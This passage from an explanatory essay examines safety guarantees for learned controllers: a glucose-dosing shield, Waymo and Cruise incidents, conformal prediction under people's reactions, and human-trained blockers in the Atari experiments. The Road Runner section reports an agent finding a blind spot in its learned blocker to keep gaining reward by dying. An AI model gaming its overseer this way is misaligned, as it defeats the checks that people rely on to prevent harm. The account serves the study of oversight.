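Kwon and colleagues then tried to recover the lost safety without retraining anything. They put a safety filter between the policy and the patient, a component that checks each proposed action as the system runs. They call theirs a predictive shield, and it works as follows:

1. The policy gives every combination of insulin dose and carbohydrate a probability.
2. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favours a rescue snack, for example 15 grams of carbohydrate, and penalises every dose of insulin. This step uses no forecast.
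3. If glucose is at least 80 mg/dL, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy rates most likely, pairs each with every possible amount of carbohydrate, and forecasts the patient's glucose under each pair.
4. The shield flags a pair if the forecast dips below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold somewhat under 180.
5. The shield penalises the flagged pairs, and the system draws its recommendation from the adjusted probabilities.

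The adjustment has a simple form. If $\pi(a|s)$ is the policy's probability for action $a$ in state $s$, the shielded probability is proportional to

$$\pi(a|s)\,e^{M(s,a)},$$

where $M$ is zero for an action without a penalty and $-5$, $-10$ or $-15$ for a flagged one. With $M=-10$, the odds of a flagged action against an unpenalised one fall by a factor of about 22,000. They never fall to zero. If the shield flags every pair it examines, all of them receive the same penalty and their order of preference stays as it was.

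The forecasts come from a neural network that has learned a small collection of typical glucose curves. For a new patient, it finds the weighted mixture of curves that best fits the patient's recent readings. This takes one least-squares calculation, so the forecasts can adapt to them without further training.

The shield helped most algorithms, but by less than the paper's summary suggests. The gains of 13 to 14 points reported there are for CPO and PPO-Lag on Type 2 patients with pumps, where CPO kept glucose in range 95 per cent of the time. On Type 1 patients, CPO gained 4.7 points and PPO-Lag 8.1, and the average over all eight algorithms was about 4.5. On Type 2 patients without pumps, RCPO and TRPO-Lag gained less than one point.

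The shield can only choose among actions that the policy already considers plausible, so it could do little for PCPO. In patients without pumps, it also made glucose more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the rescue snacks, which raise glucose suddenly, and regard the extra variability as a trade-off for avoiding severe lows. That is plausible, but the variation between training runs is more worrying. For shielded CPO on Type 2 patients without pumps, they report hypoglycaemic events at a rate of 9.7 per cent, plus or minus 16.6. With three training runs, a spread that wide is possible only if one run had nearly all of the events, at a rate of roughly 29 per cent, and the other two had almost none. Someone who deployed one of those policies at random would have had a one-in-three chance of choosing the one with the 29 per cent rate.

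The researchers compared their predictive shield with a simpler one that copies the fixed rules in commercial insulin pumps, such as stopping insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. For Type 1 patients under CPO, the fixed rules cut hypoglycaemic events from 12.4 to 1.8 per cent, while the predictive shield cut them only to 5.5 per cent. But the fixed rules raised high-glucose events from 0.3 to 7.1 per cent, while the predictive shield lowered them slightly and had the better time in range and risk index. Which shield is safer depends on the failure set. If the set contains only dangerously low glucose, the fixed rules are clearly safer in this comparison.

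The predictive shield still works when patients ignore some of the advice, at least in simulation. In a separate test covering all types of diabetes, CPO with the predictive shield kept patients' blood glucose in range 83.4 per cent of the time when patients followed every accepted recommendation, and 80.8 per cent when they followed half. The researchers did not run that test with the fixed rules.

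### When the forecast is wrong

A theorem accompanies the predictive shield. Write $\widehat{G}_\tau$ for the forecast glucose at time $\tau$ and $G_\tau$ for the true value. The theorem assumes that, for any action,

$$\Pr\left[\max_{\tau}\left(\widehat{G}_\tau-G_\tau\right)\le\varepsilon\right]\ge 1-\alpha,$$

which means that the forecast rarely overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ at any point in its horizon. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays above $70+\varepsilon$, true glucose stays above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof takes one line: a forecast that never drops below $70+\varepsilon$, and is too high by at most $\varepsilon$, cannot hide a true value below 70.

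The difficulty lies in the theorem's assumption about forecast error. The shield's threshold of 80 mg/dL sets $\varepsilon$ at 10, about twice the typical forecast error of 4.4 on held-out data. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with Type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30 for children with Type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. These averages do not strictly disprove the assumption, because they include errors in both directions and the theorem concerns only overestimates. But with an average error of 30, a margin of 10 can be reliable only if nearly all the large errors are underestimates.

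The guarantee has other gaps. It covers each decision separately, and the software makes 288 decisions a day. It covers only the pairs that the shield examines, and flagged pairs can still occur because the penalties are finite. The researchers also switched off the forecast check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range that includes the theorem's 70 mg/dL limit, because small errors there made the shield repeatedly recommend snacks.

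With the shield, safety depends on whether a forecast suits a new patient, rather than whether an old policy does. This is probably an improvement, since the forecast adapts to the patient and anyone can compare it with the sensor's readings two hours later. The forecast still fails when recent readings do not reveal an event, and Kwon and colleagues give unannounced meals and acute stress as examples. The shield's checks also made the test runs 33 to 41 times slower, which may be tolerable for software that acts every five minutes, but a car has far less time to act.

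### Waymo's crash record

The record of driverless cars on real streets can show how a learning-based system that is safe on average behaves in unusual conditions. Their software relies heavily on machine learning but is not a single policy trained purely by reinforcement learning, so this record cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock made their calculations. It became the company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026 (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to roughly 185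 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. The company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

Loupia reports that, in Waymo's figures, the advantage over human drivers is larger for pedestrians and cyclists. This suggests that Waymo's better average does not conceal more danger to people on foot, a possibility the previous section raised.

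These figures are Waymo's own, but outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a 68 per cent reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The researchers counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, and had to estimate which ones qualified. These crashes are a broader and milder set than those behind Waymo's 95 per cent figure, so the two numbers do not conflict.

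Waymo's reduction in crashes varies widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent below in San Francisco. Each percentage depends on the local human drivers as well as on the cars, so the software doesn't necessarily drive worse in San Francisco, but nobody can assume that the 68 per cent average will hold in a new city. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles supplied about 90 per cent of the 221 million miles that Waymo had logged by March 2026. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) says the company now operates in 15 cities.

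### Closed lanes and hand signals

In the same year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed sections of freeway. The company described the first cases in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

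Waymo gave two causes, which could act together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again, recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips, and began updating their software on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down inside them. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

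The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", and the company then suspended freeway trips everywhere.

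Waymo issued two recalls later that month, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed lanes, for which Waymo had no final repair beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* as a problem with intersections under manual control. According to Rivers, Waymo had already fixed one of the two faults with a software update before it filed the recall. That must be the fault involving hand signals.

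Twelve of the 13 incursions in the spring happened on two days, a real example of the clustered failures that shared software makes possible.

The June repair did not solve the problem either, because the situation it addressed later recurred. The fleet grew by about 16 per cent between the recalls, so without the number of freeway miles driven in each period, nobody can tell whether incursions became rarer per mile after it.

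Earlier recalls followed a similar pattern. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it reported that its cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. In most of these cases, behavior that works on nearly every mile, such as following the lane or obeying the signal, was wrong because conditions were unusual.

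None of this refutes the crash record. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't add to a crash count. Human drivers enter construction zones too, and the recalls include no human rate for comparison. A recall shows that a product has a defect, but the product can still be safer than the alternative.

By March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about 3 such crashes against an expected 50. Even on the pessimistic assumption that each of the 24 closed-lane incidents of 2026 had caused one more, the total would be about 27. That is little more than half the expected number, which would itself have grown with the miles driven since March. Waymo could still have advertised a much better average than human drivers, even though its cars repeatedly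 exposed road workers to a new danger.

The crash record also cannot show that the cars are safe in construction zones. Those zones make up a tiny share of the 271 million miles, and a car that passes close to a worker at speed does not appear in the crash statistics unless it hits somebody. California's response fits this evidence well. The state left the cars on city streets, where most of their record comes from, and removed them from the roads where they kept failing. This narrowed the cars' *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to be safe.

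### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

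Pulling over after a collision is usually right, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here the manoeuvre did harm because the software had misjudged the type of collision.

Cruise's record can't be compared in the same way as Waymo's because IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but had no mileage figures to calculate a rate. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks of the accident, and Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

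## How do people's reactions invalidate a guarantee?

A pedestrian who sees a robot driving faster may stop, hurry or step back onto the kerb, whereas a wet road stays just as slippery. Engineers can measure the road's friction once and use the figure with any policy, but their recordings of pedestrians describe only how people behave around the policy that was driving at the time. If the engineers change that policy, they also change the behaviour that their safety evidence describes. This is called policy-induced shift, and it can invalidate a guarantee even when the city, the weather and the people stay the same.

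In principle, a Markov decision process can represent such reactions. If the transition function $P$ described exactly how every pedestrian responds to every movement of the robot, it would remain correct under any policy. But designers never have that $P$. They estimate it from recordings of people around a robot that follows one policy, and these contain few examples of the situations another policy would create. People's responses also depend on things the state usually omits, such as whether robots have always stopped for them before.

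### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem a general form in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Reinforcement learning is another case, because the policy determines which states and actions appear in the data.

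Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results once people have responded to a model with parameters $\theta$. The model's average loss in use is then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right],$$

where $Z$ is a data point and $\ell$ measures the model's error on it. The parameters appear twice because a change to the model alters both its forecasts and the data.

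Companies usually respond to a shift by gathering new data and retraining, but the new model can cause another shift. Suppose a navigation app forecasts that a road will be congested. Drivers avoid the road, so it stays clear. After the company retrains the app on this result, it forecasts a clear road, and drivers fill it. The app can alternate between these two wrong forecasts forever, even if the company keeps retraining it.

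Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and people's behaviour changes little enough when the model changes. They simulated loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and failed to converge when they reacted strongly. The training loss of a neural network is not normally bowl-shaped, so the theorem does not cover a typical learned policy.

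A model can also become stable and still be bad for people. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be forecast accurately, however strongly the forecasts influence them, but shows that such forecasts are often undesirable. For example, a car that drives straight at pedestrians could forecast very accurately that they will jump out of the way.

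A forecast about people has performative effects only if someone sees it or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that they occur whenever a prediction concerns people. A robot in a crowd meets this condition because it acts on its forecasts many times a second, in full view of the people they concern.

### The 90th error out of 99

To pass a pedestrian safely, a car's planning software needs a limit on how wrong its forecast of the pedestrian's path could be. *Conformal prediction* calculates such a limit from past errors, without making assumptions about how the forecasting model works. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

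Suppose a company has a model that forecasts where a pedestrian will walk over the next five seconds, and will accept a 10 per cent chance that the limit is too small. It would proceed as follows:

1. Record 99 pedestrians who did not appear in the model's training data. These are the calibration data.
2. For each pedestrian, find the greatest distance between the forecast and actual positions during the five seconds. This distance is the error.
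3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the 90th. Say it is 0.5 metres.

With probability at least 90 per cent, the next pedestrian will stay within 0.5 metres of the forecast path throughout the five seconds.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, explain the reasoning by ranks. Put the new pedestrian's error together with the 99 old ones. If nothing sets the new pedestrian apart, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th old error. For $N$ recordings and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the rule is to take the error at position

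$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A poor forecasting model does not break the rule. It simply produces large errors and therefore a large radius.

The car can now plan a route that keeps its required distance from every point within 0.5 metres of the forecast path. A 10 per cent error rate would be far too high for a real street, but an error rate of one in a thousand needs at least 999 recordings. With fewer, the position given by the rule is beyond the end of the list.

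The 90 per cent is also an average over all the sets of 99 pedestrians that the company might have recorded. Feldman and colleagues note that the coverage from any one set (the share of new pedestrians who stay within the radius) follows a known distribution. With 99 recordings, the coverage is usually between about 83 and 95 per cent.

The rank argument requires the 100 errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The errors are exchangeable if the pedestrians are drawn independently from the same distribution.

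### A pedestrian who steps back

Suppose the company recorded its 99 pedestrians while the car drove past slowly and at a wide distance. Almost everyone ignored it and walked straight on, so the 90th error was only 0.5 metres. Because the radius is so small, the planning software chooses a faster route that passes much closer. The next pedestrian sees the car approaching and steps back a metre.

The new error is not exchangeable with the old ones because the recorded pedestrians met a slow, distant car, while this one met a fast car nearby. The company's arithmetic was correct, but the 90 per cent guarantee no longer holds because the company used it to choose a new route.

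Recording another 99 pedestrians around the faster car might give a radius of 1.1 metres. The software would then keep the car further away, and pedestrians would relax. The new radius would be too large, because each radius describes how people reacted to the previous policy.

Changes in pedestrians' behaviour are easier to handle when something other than the car causes them. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers pedestrians whose behaviour varies with conditions such as traffic density or visibility. The software observes the current condition, generates artificial calibration data to match it, and enlarges the radius to allow for flaws in those data. The car can measure traffic density before it chooses a route, but not how pedestrians will react to that route.

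### A margin for the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by assuming a limit on how strongly people react. Let $y_t(\pi)$ be the pedestrian's position at time $t$ when the car follows plan $\pi$. For any two plans, they show that

$$\max_t \left\|y_t(\pi')-y_t(\pi)\right\|\le L\,\|\pi'-\pi\|,$$

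where $\|\pi'-\pi\|$ is the largest difference between the two plans' commands at any moment. The number $L$ is the pedestrian's sensitivity to the car. It resembles the motor strength in Doyle's example, except that here the designers need only an upper limit.

If the car switches plans, no pedestrian's forecast error can grow by more than $L\,\|\pi'-\pi\|$. The company can therefore take the conformal radius $q$ measured under the old plan and add that amount as a margin:

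$$r_{\text{new}}=q+L\,\|\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\|.$$

The new plan depends on the new radius, so the unknown appears on both sides. The software can search for the smallest radius that works, which means solving the planning problem repeatedly. Alternatively, designers can assume that the plan changes smoothly with the radius. They then have a single number $\kappa$ such that changing the radius by one metre shifts pedestrians by at most $\kappa$ metres. When $q$ is below the old radius, this gives

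$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa\,r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the old radius is 2 metres, the new measurement is 1 metre and $\kappa$ is 0.25. The new radius is then 1.2 metres. Shrinking the radius by 0.8 metres could shift pedestrians by up to 0.2 metres, which is exactly the margin above the new measurement.

The company starts with a radius large enough that it knows the car is safe. It drives, records people's reactions, calculates the next radius and plan, and repeats. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that every new plan keeps failures within the allowed rate, as long as the calibration data were not misleading by chance. They also prove that the radius converges if $\kappa$ is below one third and the company collects enough data in each round.

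In their experiments, each round has up to a 5 per cent chance of misleading data. If the chance were the full 5 per cent and the rounds were independent, the probability of misleading data in at least one of 20 rounds would be 64 per cent. The margin probably makes actual failures rarer, but for a company that updates its policy often, the per-round guarantee is not a guarantee for the year.

### The car and the pedestrian in simulation

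Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walked in a straight line at a steady speed, apart from small random movements and a push away from the car that grew stronger as the car got closer. The researchers deliberately left this push out of the forecasting model. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was 90 per cent coverage.

With the added margin, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value and settled near 0.78, while coverage stayed at the target. Two other rules used a fixed radius of about 0.54, one calculated from data on pedestrians who did not react to the car and the other from the first round, when the car kept well away. Both gave the car a more efficient route, but their coverage fell to almost zero.

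Another rule in this test recalibrated after each round without adding a margin. Its coverage also dropped to near zero in the early rounds, then recovered once the radius stopped changing. On a real street, people would have been exposed to the car during those early rounds.

Coverage probably collapses so completely because the simulated pedestrians all follow the same rule with little noise. A car that causes one of them to move beyond the radius therefore causes nearly all of them to do so. Real pedestrians vary more, so coverage would probably fall less sharply.

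Lost coverage means that pedestrians left the area where the car's software predicted they would be, not that the car hit them. In this simulation, the push always moves pedestrians away from the car, so many of the forecast errors will have increased the distance between them. On a real street, a startled person might step toward the car, and without coverage the car has no valid limit on how far they will go.

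In the second experiment, a small four-rotor drone flew among five others whose movements came from learned policies. The margin's radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, and the drone made better progress towards its goal with the margin than under the other rules. But there were no collisions under any rule, even those without a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had trained together to avoid collisions, so they reacted little to changes in the policy. The experiment is therefore evidence that the method can reduce unnecessary caution, but it cannot show that the margin prevents accidents. It also used $\kappa=0.6$, above the one-third limit in the convergence theorem, so the theorem does not explain why the radius settled.

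### Recalibrating until the radius stops changing

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) accept that the guarantee may fail at first and look for a radius that remains correct after everyone has reacted to it. Their software drives with the current radius, records the interactions, calculates a new conformal radius, and moves the current radius most of the way towards the new one. It repeats these steps until the radius barely changes.

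Whether this process converges depends on two sensitivities: how much the traffic's behaviour changes when the radius changes, and how much the calculated radius changes when the behaviour does. If their product is below 1, each round's change is smaller than the last. With a product of 0.5, for example, an initial change of 1 metre leads to a change of at most 0.5 metres, then 0.25, and so on. Such a process is a *contraction*, and it has exactly one stable end point.

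Binny and Dixit tested this on simulated vehicles whose paths cross, with 200 test runs for each method. The "outside" columns give the share of forecasts in which the other vehicle left its predicted region. The allowed share was 15 per cent with two vehicles and 10 per cent with three.

| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Outside, two vehicles | Success, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Outside, three vehicles | Success, three vehicles |
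|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conformal radius | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with forecasts retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Success means reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision. With three vehicles, the success rate rose by 8.5 percentage points, from 88.5 to 97.0 per cent. The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 per cent is this same rise in relative terms. Nearly all of the gain depended on retraining the forecasting model, since recalibration alone did slightly worse than calibrating once.

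The same calibration produced a radius that was far too large with two vehicles and too small with three. The two vehicles sometimes blocked each other and stopped. When all three vehicles used a conformal radius, forecasts missed four times as often as allowed. A designer therefore cannot assume that ignoring reactions is cautious, or correct for them by always enlarging or always shrinking the radius.

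The better success rate with two vehicles came with slightly more collisions, three in 200 runs compared with none for the single calibration. With three vehicles and recalibration without retraining, the radius began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran further rounds, which suggests that the contraction condition did not hold in that case.

A larger obstacle to using this method among people is that its first round has no safety margin. In most of the tests, between a third and 58 per cent of the runs in that round ended in a collision. A company could run this round in a simulator, but it would then learn the reactions of simulated people. For this reason, the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues starts from a safe radius.

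### When a person stops fitting the model

Recalibration takes hundreds of encounters, but a robot may have only a second or two to respond to someone who behaves unexpectedly. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) therefore adjust the forecast during the encounter.

Their model assumes that a person walks towards a goal and prefers direct routes. The probability of a movement $u$ from position $x$ is proportional to

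$$e^{\beta\,Q(x,u)},$$

where $Q$ is higher for movements that lead more directly to the goal. Economists and psychologists usually read $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model fits. A high $\beta$ produces a narrow forecast along the direct route, while a $\beta$ near zero makes every movement equally likely and spreads the forecast in all directions.

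After each step, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each value of $\beta$. Suppose it starts with a 90 per cent probability that the model fits well. The person then steps sideways to avoid spilled coffee that the robot's sensors have missed. Such a step has a probability of 1 per cent if the model fits and 12 per cent if it does not. One sideways step lowers the probability that the model fits from 90 per cent to about 43, and another lowers it to about 6. The forecast spreads out, and the robot gives the person more room even though it has no information about the coffee.

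Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. When people walked around a spill, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance with the adaptive forecast. With $\beta$ fixed high or low, it came closer to people and took longer to reach its goal. When people walked to a place that was not on the robot's list of goals, all three methods kept similar distances, but the quadcopter reached its goal several seconds sooner with the adaptive forecast.

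Confidence-aware forecasts of people's movements were too slow to compute for a fast robot in a busy room. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, report that earlier demonstrations used slow robots and at most two people. They update the forecasts 125 times a second by simulating many possible paths for each person in parallel on a graphics processor. They also tested the method on a real robot among several people.

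These forecasts widen when a person behaves unexpectedly, whatever the cause, so they would also widen if someone reacted oddly to the robot. But Fisac and colleagues assume that people do not react to the robot, and their tests used recorded walks, which cannot change when a quadcopter flies past. The tests therefore do not show what happens when a wider forecast changes the robot's route and the new route changes the person's behaviour.

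The 1 per cent limit on collision risk is also optimistic. To save time, the software treats the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole route, and relies on frequent replanning to correct the difference. Even the widest forecast assumes people stand still or walk at about 1 metre per second, so it does not cover a running child.

### Smooth reactions and a safe start

The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues has the strongest guarantee of these, and it depends on $L$. A finite $L$ means that a small change in the car's plan causes at most a proportionate change in where people go. But many decisions at a kerb switch abruptly. A pedestrian who would only just have decided to cross in front of a car at 20 kilometres per hour may wait if it approaches at 21. Five seconds later, the pedestrian would be several metres from where they would have been if they had crossed.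 An $L$ large enough to cover such a switch would require a huge margin for every small change of plan.

Even for smooth reactions, the formula for $L$ can give values too large to be useful, because the bound grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. For the simulated car and pedestrian, always at least 0.8 apart, it gives roughly 190. A change of 1 in the car's speed would require a margin of 190, although the pedestrian would walk only 2.5 in the whole run if left alone.

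Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, by comparing people's reactions to plans with different radii. This gives more practical numbers but makes the guarantee somewhat less certain. Measuring the reaction to a bold plan also requires either trying it on people before anyone has shown it to be safe or trusting that a simulator accurately predicts their reactions.

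They consider a safe starting policy easy to find, because designers can choose a very large radius. That is reasonable on an empty road, but on a narrow pavement a radius of several metres may leave the robot no route. It would then also collect no data about how people react when it moves. A later section discusses this problem of excessive caution.

All the guarantees based on recalibration also assume that the same policy always produces the same reactions. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly assume that the map $\mathcal{D}$ does not change over time. But people learn. Someone who meets a delivery robot for the first time may wait for it to pass, then step out without looking after three months of seeing it stop for everyone. The company has not changed its policy, so these methods give it no reason to add a margin. Regular recalibration would detect the new habit, but only after people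 had started stepping out in front of the robot.

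## Can a human supervisor supply the missing safety?

Someone who watches a delivery robot every day could notice that pedestrians have started stepping out in front of it, and could stop it well before the company recalibrates it. If such supervision were reliable, we would have much less need for guarantees that survive a change in conditions, because a person could handle dangers the software's guarantee didn't cover.

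### Four and a half hours of Atari

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested the idea on three Atari video games. They define a catastrophe as an action that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Their scheme has three stages:

1. An untrained agent (the usual word for a program that learns by reinforcement) plays a slowed-down game while a person watches. The person can block any action before it takes effect, substitute a safe one and give the agent a penalty.
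2. The researchers train a neural network, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold so that it blocks doubtful actions.
3. The blocker takes over from the person for good, and the agent trains for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Two of the researchers did the watching, which took about four and a half hours. Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so they chose outcomes to forbid. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not die on the first level.

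Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the blocker in place, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell 50-fold, from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but had no blocker, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A policy that keeps learning therefore needs a permanent outside check, even if it has behaved well so far.

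### Why Road Runner went badly

The Road Runner agent could gain points by dying, because it scored more on the first level than on the second and dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the others, and the blocker failed to stop it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate 20-fold to its final value of 0.0001.

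Better labels helped, but the blocker still learns from situations the agent gets into early in its training, and then has to guard the agent after its behaviour has changed. This distribution shift is caused by the agent's own learning, which makes it more dangerous than an accidental one, because training will tend to find and exploit any mistake by the blocker that earns the agent more reward. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge the shift and suggest bringing the person back from time to time to label the new behaviour.

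In a much harsher test, the Pong blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents of other designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But that zone is just a strip of the screen, which the blocker could learn from 120 examples. A robot can endanger a pedestrian in far more varied ways.

### The labour of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend watching as

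$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

$\rho$ was low because an untrained agent often tries forbidden moves. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than a year of full-time work. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and deadly ledges, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching, because an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges.

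The experiment also covered only dangers that the agent could avoid at the last moment. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to dangers that need earlier action. In one simulated task, a puck takes about 13 steps to brake from full speed, so blocking its final move before a collision does not prevent it. The software predicts several steps ahead with a learned model of the puck's motion, and a planner takes over if the blocker judges any predicted state to be dangerous. This nearly eliminated catastrophes in the puck tasks, while a version of the original method worked only when the puck could stop at once.

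A person still had to watch for three to five hours per task. Xu and colleagues kept the time that low by hiding the penalty for hitting the obstacle and sometimes starting the agent near it, so that the agent kept making mistakes. Nobody could train an agent this way around pedestrians. The prediction also fails if the learned model no longer matches how the world moves.

Newer systems automate most of the corrections. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. Under a standard method of human correction, the operator controlled the arm for 54 per cent of the training steps. Lin and colleagues added software that decides when to hand control to one of two automatic helpers, one that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path and one that follows a task plan. The operator's share fell to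 0.77 per cent, and the final success rate rose from 84 to 90 per cent. An earlier system, *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), had cut human interventions by 57 per cent.

The 0.77 per cent is the share of steps under human control, not the share of time spent watching. The operator in Lin and colleagues' system remains the safety backstop, and took over mainly early in training, when the arm could still get into unsafe states. Automation has removed most of the work, but someone must still watch a robot that needs help on about one step in 130.

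People may also step in for the wrong reasons. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots during training. They tended to intervene when the robot stalled, and their action was better than the robot's for completing the task in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. This does not directly measure safety, but a supervisor who reacts to a lack of progress may be slow to stop a robot that is moving steadily towards somebody's hand.

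### Robots that ask for help

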